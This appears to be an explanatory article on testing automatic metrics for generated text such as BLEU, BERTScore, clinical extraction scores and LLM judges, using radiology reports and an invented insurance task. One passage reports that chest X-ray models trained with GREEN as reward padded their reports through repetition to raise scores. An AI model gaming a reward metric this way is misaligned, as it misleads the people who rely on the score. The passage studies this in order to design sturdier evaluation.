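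Sai and colleagues applied their edits to references from six tasks, including translation, dialogue and captioning. Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much each kind of edit changed a text, from 0 to 10. Ratings from two random halves of the group had a correlation of 0.79. The checklist also included harmless edits, such as writing "two" for "2", which should leave a score unchanged.

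When the edit replaced a reply in a conversation with a stock response such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", people penalized it heavily, but none of the dialogue metrics penalized it properly. In texts generated from data, most metrics failed to detect when names were removed or irrelevant text was added. Even the metrics that had agreed best with people in ordinary correlation tests failed to detect added negations and changed numbers in translations, so correlation alone would not have revealed these faults.

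The human scores are averages for each kind of edit, so they cannot distinguish a dangerous change to a number, such as a 3 cm mass being reported as 8 cm, from a trivial one.

The person making the edits may also misjudge how serious they are. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 100 CT reports three times, in a fixed style for each report and with up to seven planted errors. Radiologists who did not know which errors were planted logged more errors in texts with more planted errors, but on average only 70–84% of the planted number. They rated 29% of the errors they logged as clinically significant, although every planted error was meant to be. People should therefore check a sample of the edits before using them to judge a metric. Planting different numbers of errors is also useful, because a sound metric's score should fall steadily as the number rises.

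Edits can cover only the errors that someone thought of. A system may make other errors, or make several at once in a text that is also badly written.

### Separate scores for different cases

An average over a test set can hide which cases account for the score. To check this, a team can label each case by whether its reference follows a common pattern and by how often its content occurs in the training data, then report a score for each group. A system passes if its lead over the highest baseline score holds in the groups the team cares about. If the whole lead comes from formulaic cases, a higher average isn't evidence of better content.

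The team can apply the same split within a text by reporting ROUGE-1 recall separately for template words and content words.

Besides recall for the rarest quarter of CT findings, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues measured it for the most common quarter.

| System | Rare findings | Common findings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMF | 0.000 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| CT-CHAT | 0.035 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| HULU-Med | 0.058 | 0.300 | 0.241 |
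| CLarGen | 0.628 | 0.622 | −0.006 |

They treat a large difference between the two recall figures as a sign of template collapse, but the difference alone can mislead. HULU-Med has the largest difference, even though it found more of both kinds of finding than SAMF and CT-CHAT did. A system that found nothing would have a difference of zero. Readers need both recall figures, and they also need precision, because a system can raise its recall by reporting every disease for every patient.

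Groups of rare cases are usually small, so their scores are uncertain. The labels can also be wrong if a program assigns them. A low overlap score on unusual references does not prove that the system got the content wrong, because unusual wording is harder to match even when the content is correct.

### Repetition

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of inputs that receive the system's most frequent output. It can't detect repetition when a system changes a word or two between outputs, so the team should also calculate the effective vocabulary, which Maye-Lasserre and colleagues applied to word pairs in CT reports. If one phrase makes up 97% of a system's output and three others make up 1% each, its effective vocabulary is only 1.2 phrases.

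A common alternative, distinct-2, divides the number of different word pairs by the total number of pairs. The first number counts a pair once, even if the system uses it a thousand times. HULU-Med has a higher distinct-2 than CLarGen (0.080 to 0.054), but CLarGen has the larger effective vocabulary. HULU-Med used many pairs rarely and built most of its text from a smaller number of pairs.

The number of distinct words or phrases in the generated texts should be compared with the number in an equal quantity of human-written texts for the same inputs. The quantities need to match because larger collections contain more distinct phrases, and the inputs need to match because repetition may be correct. If most patients are healthy, for example, many of their reports may rightly be identical. A count far below the human one is a warning, but a count near it proves little, since a program that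 wrote random words would also have a very large vocabulary.

Repetition is a fault of the system, and it is evidence about the metric only when the team compares it with the metric's scores. If the most repetitive systems score highest and also miss more of the content, the metric is rewarding template wording.

### Agreement with people

Meta-evaluation usually compares the metric's scores with people's ratings of the same texts. The raters need to see the input, because if they see only the reference, they will judge similarity to it and repeat its mistakes.

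Kendall's tau, which several of the studies described earlier used, comes from counting pairs. With *n* texts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the metric and the raters put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose raters rank four reports W, X, Y and Z from best to worst, and the metric scores them 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, only W and X are in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2. Ties are common when texts are scored individually, because many get a BLEU score of zero. A variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties.

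*DiffScore* (2026) reports an average tau of 0.219 for BLEU and 0.196 for ROUGE-L on single translations into English from seven languages. If there were no ties, these values would mean that BLEU put about 61% of pairs in the right order and ROUGE-L about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two other common measures are Pearson's *r*, which shows how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's correlation, which applies the same calculation to ranks.

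### Single texts and whole systems

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for agreement at segment level and at system level:

$$r_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{corr}(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \text{corr}(\bar X, \bar Y)$$

*X<sub>i</sub>* contains the human scores of every system's text for input *i*, and *Y<sub>i</sub>* the metric's scores. *X̄* and *Ȳ* contain each system's average over all *n* inputs. The two levels can give very different results, as in this example with two systems and four inputs:

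| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, system A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| People, system B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Metric, system A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Metric, system B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The metric correctly ranks system A first on average, but it gives the better text the higher score for only one of the four inputs. That might be enough for choosing between systems, but not for identifying bad reports in a hospital or for use as a training reward, where each text's score matters.

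*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes another choice at segment level, between computing one correlation over all the texts and averaging the correlations computed for each input. For formulaic texts, the pooled correlation may make an overlap metric look better than it is. Routine cases are easy to write and easy to match, so they get high scores from both people and the metric, and this alone produces a correlation. Comparing only texts written for the same input removes the effect.

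Reiter reviewed 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations, from 34 papers. He classed correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those from 0.70 up to 0.85 as medium, following the standards of a German institute that assesses medical treatments. Most system-level correlations for translation were medium or high. Correlations were poor for single translations, and for other kinds of text generation they were poor for both systems and single texts. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for quick checks during the development of translation systems, but not for other tasks, single texts or testing scientific hypotheses.

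Even in translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings has varied widely from year to year. In WMT's annual measurements on news translation, the correlation for German to English ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. A team therefore has to repeat the test when its systems or data change. Reiter also found only one paper that compared BLEU's ranking of systems with how well people performed a task using the systems' output, and all the correlations it reported were low or negative.

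In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova and colleagues tested 21 metrics on 2,460 descriptions of restaurants and hotels generated by three systems. Three crowd workers rated each description for informativeness, naturalness and quality. The highest correlation between an overlap metric and informativeness was 0.30, for single-word BLEU with one system on one dataset. For that same system and dataset, the number of words per sentence had a slightly higher correlation, 0.33. In one example, the reference was "the donatello has internet" and a system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". People rated this output 6 out of 6, but the overlap metrics averaged 1.4 on the same scale.

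The metrics did better on bad texts. For descriptions that people rated as uninformative, correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with at most about 0.2 for the rest. But no more than 7% of the texts had low ratings, so these higher correlations hardly affected the overall result.

Novikova and colleagues also tested whether metric scores could be used to pick the better of two descriptions. Accuracy was between 31% and 50%, compared with 25–45% for random scores. These figures are low partly because people often rated two texts equally, while the metrics almost never gave two texts the same score. Rounding the metric scores to the raters' six-point scale improved accuracy on one dataset.

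Their more favourable conclusion about the system level is based on little evidence, since each of the three datasets had only two systems. The system with more overlap had the higher informativeness rating in all three datasets but the lower quality rating in two, although these quality differences were small.

### Raters, outliers and small samples

Agreement between raters is a useful yardstick for a metric. If two experts' rankings have a tau of only 0.40, nobody should expect a metric to reach 0.80 against either of them. But raters may disagree so much that a mediocre metric matches their level of agreement, so comparing a metric only with them is not enough. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) therefore places a metric on a scale between a trivial baseline and human annotators. If text length had a tau of 0.20 and the experts 0.40, a metric at 0.30 would be halfway. The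 words-per-sentence result shows why the baseline is necessary.

The choice of raters also affects the outcome. Oliva and colleagues note that in the weather-forecast study by Reiter and Belz, most metrics matched non-experts' ratings better than experts' ratings. Non-experts may be suitable for judging fluency, but they can't tell whether a scan shows an effusion. A paper should state who the raters were and how many there were. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a survey in which only 57% of papers gave the number of raters.

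A single very bad system can make a metric look excellent. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recalculated Pearson's *r* for the 2019 WMT systems after removing those whose human scores were far from the rest. To identify them, they used the median absolute deviation,

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\big(|s - \text{median}(s)|\big)$$

where *s* stands for the human scores, and removed any system more than 2.5 times this distance from the median. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier itself inflates it.

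| Metric and languages | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU, Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation directly with the source text. Its correlation of 0.92 came almost entirely from giving one terrible system a low score, and its scores for the other systems had no relation to people's judgements. For Gujarati, removing a bad system raised BLEU's correlation, but this hid a real error because BLEU had scored that system too highly. Since one system can change the correlation this much, a team that includes a constant baseline among its systems should report the correlation with and without it.

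The samples of systems are also very small, typically 10 to 15 per language pair. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. With ten systems, an observed *r* of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95.

For most metrics, bootstrapping is an easy way to estimate a confidence interval for the correlation. The team draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several candidates share a reference, the team should draw references at random and include all the candidates for each one, since an error in a reference affects all of their scores.

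Developers usually want to know whether one system is better than another, so Mathur and colleagues also compared pairs of systems. They counted how often relying on a metric would lead developers to accept a change that people did not consider an improvement, and how often it would lead them to reject one that people did. Requiring a larger score gain reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. They concluded that no metric they tested could replace human evaluation.

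### The tests on an invented task

Suppose an insurer wants a system to write one-sentence reports on photographs of roofs after a storm, and has 1,000 test photographs. The reference report is "the roof is in good condition" for 800 of them, "the roof is missing some tiles" for 160 and "the roof is sagging in places" for 40. A sagging roof can collapse, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary visit from an inspector. The insurer therefore requires the system to recognise at least 70% of sagging roofs and raise false alarms on at most 10% of sound ones.

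Model A has learned the references' exact wording. Model B generates "roof in good condition", "some roof tiles missing" or "roof sagging in places". Inspectors who can see the photographs rate how useful the reports are from 1 to 5.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Gap | Damaged roofs found (of 200) | Sagging roofs found (of 40) | False alarms (of 800) | Inspectors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.927 | 0.033 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
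| Always "good condition" | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.898 | 0.039 | 65 | 5 | 80 | 2.6 |
| Model B | 0.753 | 0.140 | 158 | 30 | 40 | 4.1 |

Reports picked at random from the training set score 0.844, so the constant text is the highest floor. Model A scores 0.020 above that floor. Model B scores 0.154 below it despite finding almost four times as much damage as model A, so the metric fails the floor test. Shuffling the references puts model B first and the constant text last. When the team gives model A blank images, the model writes "the roof is in good condition" every time and keeps 98% of its score.

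To test the metric with edited sentences, the team starts with the reference "the roof is missing some tiles". The false version "the roof is missing no tiles" has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.83, while the accurate paraphrase "several tiles have come off" has a score of 0.18.

Scoring each roof condition separately shows that model A's lead comes from sound roofs, where it scores 1.00 and model B scores 0.77. On roofs with missing tiles, model A scores 0.63 and model B scores 0.68. On sagging roofs, model A scores 0.67 without recognising any of them, while model B scores 0.70 and recognises three-quarters. Template words such as "the roof is in" raise the score nearly as much as the correct finding does.

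The most frequent report makes up 80% of the references, 96% of model A's output and 80% of model B's. The effective vocabulary, calculated over whole reports instead of n-grams, is 1.8 for the references, 1.2 for model A and 1.8 for model B.

ROUGE-1 puts only one of the six pairs of systems in the same order as the inspectors, which gives a tau of −0.67. The gap and the number of damaged roofs found both have a tau of 1. This is modest evidence because, with four systems, a random score would match the inspectors' order one time in 24.

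The insurer can reject model A, which found none of the 40 sagging roofs. The 95% interval for its true rate goes no higher than about 9%. Model B found 75% of them, but its interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the insurer needs photographs of more sagging roofs to tell whether model B meets the 70% requirement.

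## Whether newer metrics avoid the fault

Researchers have tried to repair word matching by giving rare words more weight, comparing words by meaning, extracting the facts from each text, or asking a language model to find the errors. The earlier nodule example is a quick test of these repairs. For the reference "there is a small nodule in the left upper lobe", BLEU ranked the wrong candidate A, "there is a small effusion in the left lower lobe", above the correct candidate B, "left upper lobe contains one small nodule".

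### Giving rare words more weight

Weighting words by rarity requires their frequencies, so suppose there are 1,000 references, all of the form "there is a (size) (finding) in the (side) (level) lobe". The size is "small" or "large", the side is "left" or "right", and the level is "upper" or "lower", with each of these words in half the references. The finding is one of ten, all equally common, and the four choices are independent.

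NIST weights an n-gram by how hard its last word is to predict from the words before it. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, defines the weight as

$$\text{Info}(w_1 \dots w_n) = \log_2 \frac{\text{count}(w_1 \dots w_{n-1})}{\text{count}(w_1 \dots w_n)}$$

For a single word, the numerator of the fraction is the total number of words in the references. "There" is one word in ten, so its weight is 3.3, compared with 4.3 for "left" and 6.6 for "nodule". The pair "there is" has a weight of zero, because "is" always follows "there". For each n-gram length, NIST adds up the weights of the matching n-grams and divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate. It then sums the results for lengths one to five and multiplies the total by a length penalty.

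Before NIST's length penalty, candidate B scores higher, 4.00 to 3.47. The long runs of template wording that helped candidate A on BLEU now add very little. But candidate B has only seven words to the reference's ten, and NIST penalizes short text even more harshly than BLEU does. The penalty reduces candidate B's score to 2.34, so candidate A, the wrong report, again scores higher.

Doddington expected the weighting to make the score harder to game, since the most likely matches would add the least. In his test on six commercial Chinese-to-English translation systems, the weighting raised the correlation between single-word matches and adequacy from 0.977 to 0.990. For three-word runs, it lowered the correlation from 0.948 to 0.845, possibly because the references were too small a sample to estimate how often longer runs occur.

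CIDEr, a captioning metric, also weights n-grams by rarity. As Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, explain, it averages the cosine similarity between the candidate and each reference. The usual weight of an n-gram *g* in a text, and the score for one n-gram length, are

$$v(g) = \text{count}(g)\cdot\log\frac{N}{N_g}, \qquad \text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{v_C \cdot v_{R_j}}{\lVert v_C\rVert\,\lVert v_{R_j}\rVert}$$

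*N* is the number of inputs, *N<sub>g</sub>* is the number of inputs whose references contain *g*, and *m* is the number of references for the input. The vectors *v<sub>C</sub>* and *v<sub>R<sub>j</sub></sub>* list the weights of the n-grams in the candidate and the reference. A phrase that occurs in the references for every input has a weight of log 1, which is zero, so a constant template adds nothing to the score.

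CrystalBLEU removes frequent n-grams altogether. Eghbali and Pradel designed it for computer code, where even unrelated programs share a lot of syntax, and presented it in *CrystalBLEU* (2022). If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of the *k* most frequent n-grams in a corpus, the precision becomes

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g \notin S_k} \min\big(\text{count}_C(g),\ \text{count}_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g \notin S_k} \text{count}_C(g)}$$

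and the rest of the calculation is the same as for BLEU. In the invented corpus, ten n-grams occur in every reference, including "lobe", "in the" and "there is a". The table uses a *k* of 10, which removes exactly these.

| Metric | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0 |
| NIST without length penalty | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| NIST | 3.47 | 2.34 |
| CIDEr, single words | 0.14 | 0.26 |
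| CrystalBLEU | 0.29 | 0 |

Only CIDEr ranks candidate B above candidate A when length is taken into account. CrystalBLEU removes some of candidate A's undeserved credit, but candidate B still has no matching four-word sequence, so its geometric mean remains zero.

Eghbali and Pradel measured CrystalBLEU's gain by its distinguishability, the ratio of a metric's average score for pairs of programs that do the same thing to its average score for pairs that do different things:

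$$d = \frac{m(\text{pairs with the same behaviour})}{m(\text{pairs with different behaviour})}$$

By this measure, CrystalBLEU separated similar from unrelated programs better than BLEU on three datasets. It also did better than CodeBLEU, a BLEU variant that accounts for program structure. But Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, cites the developers of a rival metric, who point out that anyone can raise this ratio, *d*, by exponentiating the scores. Squaring has a similar effect. If a metric gives every similar pair 0.6 and every unrelated pair 0.3, *d* is 2, and squaring the scores raises it to 4 without changing the order of any two pairs.

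A test based on rankings avoids this problem. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, found that CrystalBLEU ranked copied programs above independently written ones better than a dedicated plagiarism detector did, once comments and import statements were removed. Filtering out shared syntax therefore helps to find copied code, but it helps less with code that looks right and does the wrong thing, the programming equivalent of a template with wrong facts. Ebrahim and Joy cite a study of 3,117 pairs of Python programs in which CrystalBLEU failed to detect that similar-looking programs behaved differently. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, asked 11 experts to judge generated scripts for driving simulations. Of the text metrics tested, plain edit similarity agreed best with the experts, ahead of BLEU and CrystalBLEU.

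All three metrics use rarity as a stand-in for importance, and the two can be very different. In the invented corpus, a report that wrongly puts the nodule in the right lung scores 0.93 on single-word CIDEr, because "left" and "right" are common and have low weights. A report that correctly says "spot" instead of "nodule" scores 0.08. No reference contains "spot", so standard CIDEr programs give it the highest possible weight, and it dominates the comparison. Stock phrases such as "no pulmonary embolism" would also get little weight, even when they answer the doctor's question.

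CrystalBLEU depends on *k* in the same way. The example published with *CrystalBLEU* sets *k* to 500, and Naik used 50. In the invented corpus, even a *k* of 28 would remove "left", "right", "upper" and "lower", so a mistake about the nodule's position would no longer affect single-word precision.

### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore replaces spelling with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents words in their context. Words that people use in similar ways have similar embeddings. BERTScore compares every word in the candidate with every word in the reference and keeps the best match for each:

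$$P = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\max_{r \in R}\cos(c, r), \qquad R_{\text{ec}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\max_{c \in C}\cos(c, r)$$

BERTScore is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two words in the candidate and three in the reference. The candidate's words have best matches of 0.87 and 0.93, which average to a precision of 0.90. The reference's words have best matches of 0.87, 0.48 and 0.93, which average to a recall of 0.76. The BERTScore is therefore 0.82.

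This gives candidate B credit for writing "one" instead of "a". But the same step gives candidate A credit for writing "effusion" instead of "nodule", because both words name something a radiologist might see in a lung, and they occur in similar sentences. "Left" and "right" are closer still. If *k* of a text's *L* words are wrong and each has a best match of *s*, the score is roughly

$$1 - \frac{k}{L}(1 - s)$$

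ROUGE-1 is the case where *s* is zero. If *s* were 0.8, candidate A would score 0.96, compared with its ROUGE-1 of 0.80. The real score would be somewhat lower because a wrong word also changes the embeddings of its neighbours. When the template is shared, BERTScore can therefore penalize a wrong fact less than word matching does. Anschütz and colleagues found a similar problem with negation in metrics built on neural language models.

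To test this, Caglayan and colleagues treated one of COCO's five sets of human-written captions as a system's output, replaced certain words, and scored the result against the other four sets.

| Change | Words changed | BLEU | CIDEr | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.95 | 0.896 | 0.551 |
| "Woman" becomes "man" | 0.5% | 19.63 | 0.889 | 0.549 |
| "A" becomes an unknown word | 16.7% | 9.20 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
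| Random content words become unknown words | 16.7% | 13.63 | 0.500 | 0.413 |

Of BLEU, CIDEr and BERTScore, only BERTScore penalised the loss of content words more than the loss of "a", an improvement on BLEU, which did the opposite. But BERTScore barely fell when every "woman" was changed to "man". COCO captions have about ten words each, so roughly one caption in twenty now described the wrong person. A metric that scored those captions zero would have fallen by about 5%, while BLEU fell by 1.6%, CIDEr by 0.8% and BERTScore by 0.4%.

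They also ran a constant baseline, which gives the same answer to every test input. For each dataset, they searched the training texts for the sentence that earned the highest BLEU score when used this way. For COCO it was "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", and for a collection of everyday conversations it was "Where do you want to go?" The table shows how much of a trained system's score the fixed sentence reached.

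| Dataset | BLEU | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 26% | 63% | 7% | 59% |
| VATEX videos, English | 40% | 75% | 8% | 83% |
| VATEX videos, Chinese | 72% | 89% | 16% | 89% |
| DailyDialog conversations | 61% | 74% | 40% | 78% |

BERTScore's floor is about as high as ROUGE-L's, even though Caglayan and colleagues rescaled its scores to spread them out. They also chose the sentences to suit BLEU, so choosing them to suit BERTScore might have raised its floor further. CIDEr's floor was much lower, particularly on the captions. A neural system's COCO captions still scored higher than human-written ones on all four metrics, including CIDEr, where the system scored 1.05 and people scored 0.88.

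Naik compared BERTScore with whether generated programs pass their tests, a firmer measure of quality. On 164 programming problems, the model StarChat2 solved 37% and CodeLLaMA solved 2%, yet BERTScore was 0.84 for CodeLLaMA and 0.57 for StarChat2. BLEU ranked the two models correctly on these problems, and BERTScore did so on a second set. CodeBERTScore, a version for programs, correlated at only 0.16 with passing the tests but at 0.72 with the edit similarity between the generated program and the reference, so it was mostly measuring resemblance to the reference.

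### Extracting the facts

A metric can also discard the wording and compare only the facts that a program finds in each text. SPICE, the captioning metric from Anderson and colleagues, turns a caption into a set of objects, attributes and relations. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" becomes a girl, a court, a young girl, a standing girl, a tennis court, and a girl on top of a court. The caption about a giraffe standing on top of a green field shares none of these, so the shared phrase "standing on top of a" adds nothing to the score. SPICE computes the F1 of the two sets and counts synonyms such as "veggies" and "vegetables" as matches.

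On the systems from the 2015 COCO competition, SPICE's correlation with human judgements was 0.88, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. But SPICE gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong colour lowers the score as much as a wrong relation between two people. It also depends on a parser that can analyse a sentence incorrectly.

CheXbert, which is used to compute many clinical F1 scores for chest X-rays, checks a report against 14 fixed labels and marks each one as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Candidate A reports an effusion where the reference has a nodule, so its F1 is 0, while candidate B's is 1. The score therefore fully corrects the fault for this error. But a report that puts the nodule in the wrong lung or gives it the wrong size also has an F1 of 1. CheXbert has no label for a kidney stone on a CT scan, so omitting one doesn't lower the score.

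RadGraph-F1 covers more, because its program marks the words for body parts and observations, records whether each observation is present or absent, and links the marked words to show, for example, where a nodule is. The reference has five marked words. Candidate A has three of them ("small", "left" and "lobe"), and candidate B has all five.

RadGraph-F1's wider coverage lets template wording score well again. "No pleural effusion" contains an observation marked as absent, so a fixed normal report earns credit for every such statement it shares with the reference. In the CT comparison by Corbière and colleagues, RadGraph-F1 and BERTScore each ranked the fixed report first on three of the four datasets, whereas clinical F1 ranked it last on every dataset where they computed it. Of the two extraction metrics, clinical F1 ignores normal findings, while RadGraph-F1 lets them dominate the score.

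### Asking a language model to find the errors

LLM judges need no fixed list of conditions. RadMatch, the error count from the comparison of CT models, uses a language model to list, pair and grade the findings in separate stages. The model reads each report separately and records each finding's side, measurements and any change since an earlier scan. It also rates each finding's significance as critical, urgent, notable or routine. Fixed rules and the language model later compare each pair on ten attributes, including location, size and certainty. Errors at any level except routine count as significant.

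Candidate A has two errors, a missed nodule and an unsupported effusion, and candidate B has none. The words "there is a" don't affect either count. An error's significance depends on what could happen to the patient and why the doctor ordered the scan, not on how common the wording is.

Corbière and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely RadMatch and earlier metrics agreed with radiologists' error counts on four sets of reports. Like RadMatch, CRIMSON and GREEN are LLM judges.

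| Metric | ReXVal (X-ray, all errors) | RadEvalExpert (X-ray, significant errors) | RadPref (X-ray, significant errors) | MetricEval-BodyCT (CT, significant errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
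| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

RadMatch has the highest agreement on all four. ROUGE-L's agreement on ReXVal was 0.56, below the 0.59 reached by the candidate's word count alone. On RadEvalExpert, where models wrote the candidates, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEU were almost unrelated to the radiologists' counts. The same is true of the CT reports with planted errors, where rewriting in a different style probably masked the factual changes.

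RadMatch's 0.45 on CT, compared with the radiologists' 0.40, does not show that it outperforms them. The confidence intervals overlap, and the radiologists' agreement on significance was low. On all errors, RadMatch reached 0.53, compared with 0.69 for the radiologists.

Some of RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert also came from comparing reports on different patients. When Corbière and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same scan, the lead fell from 0.27 to 0.10.

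The separate stages add little to the agreement. Corbière and colleagues also asked the same language model how many significant errors each report contained, and this single question did about as well (0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 on CT). On all errors in the CT reports it did better, at 0.66. The stages do provide a record that people can check. Radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They kept only 75 of the 100 errors it had marked as significant, and downgraded most of the others. Since they saw each decision before judging it, they may have been inclined to agree.

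Some LLM judges work without a reference, so their scores don't depend on its wording. Wu, Wan and colleagues had GPT models read code and rate descriptions of it. In one example, a function multiplies the price by 0.9 for members. A generated description correctly mentions a 10% discount, but BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all give it low scores because the reference, a comment by the programmer, is worded differently. The judge could confirm the discount from the code. Wu, Wan and colleagues report that their method's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, well above BERTScore's. The result depended heavily on the prompt, including the role they gave the model, such as reviewer or author of the code.

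### New ways to earn a high score

A metric that resists templates when people use it for evaluation can still fail as a training reward, because training searches for whatever raises the score. GREEN asks a language model to count the findings that match the reference and the clinically significant errors. Its score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

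Under GREEN, a report with three matches and two errors scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the report repeats its three correct statements and the judge counts them again, the score rises to 6/8, or 0.75, with no new information. Corbière and colleagues describe an earlier project that trained chest X-ray models with GREEN as the judge. The models' reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

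They then tested padding on the 200 ReXVal candidates. Writing each report out twice raised the average GREEN score by 0.08. RadMatch's error count hardly changed, because RadMatch pairs a repeated finding with the same reference finding as the original. Adding five generic statements of normal findings to the end of each report also made almost no difference to RadMatch's count, but adding three vague statements about possible abnormalities raised it by 2.3 errors.

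RadMatch has a different weakness. It can favour reports that contain very little information, as the high rank of the normal template showed. Readers therefore need to see recall next to the error count.

Answers that stay the same for every input have also scored well with some LLM judges, so a team needs to score such an answer as a baseline for these metrics as much as for BLEU.

### Why overlap metrics remain in use

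BLEU can score thousands of reports in seconds on an ordinary computer. On two graphics cards, RadMatch takes 7 to 13 seconds to score a chest X-ray report and 50 seconds to score a body CT report. Processing 32 reports at once reduces the time per report to about 0.6 seconds for chest X-rays and 4 seconds for body CTs. RadMatch is therefore fast enough for a final evaluation, but in a training run that scored eight reports for each of 5,000 CT scans, the scoring would take about 44 hours.

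The result also depends on which language model acts as the judge. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models, and seven of them had a tau between 0.40 and 0.48 on significant CT errors. The smallest, a medical model with four billion parameters, reached only 0.17. Judges that rank reports similarly can still find different numbers of errors. On the same CT reports, Gemma 4 31B found an average of 2.18 errors and GPT-4.1 found 2.91, so error counts can't be compared between a paper that used one of these judges and a paper that used the other.

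The same judge can also give different results on repeated runs. When Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch four times on the same server, 99.5% of the ReXVal reports had the same count every time, but only 76% of the CT reports did. The differences mostly cancelled out in the averages. With CRIMSON, which used a commercial model, only 19% of the CT reports kept the same score over five runs. BLEU gives the same score for the same texts if the program and settings are the same.

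A company can change or withdraw a commercial model used as a judge, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores. For this reason, Corbière and colleagues ask researchers to publish the version of RadMatch and the name of the judge with every score. Open models reduce the problem because a team can keep an exact copy of the judge, and a hospital can run one without sending its reports off site.

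A team that has to check many small changes a day can keep an overlap metric for those checks and run a finding-by-finding judge on a few hundred outputs before drawing conclusions about accuracy. Judging 300 CT reports at four seconds each takes 20 minutes.
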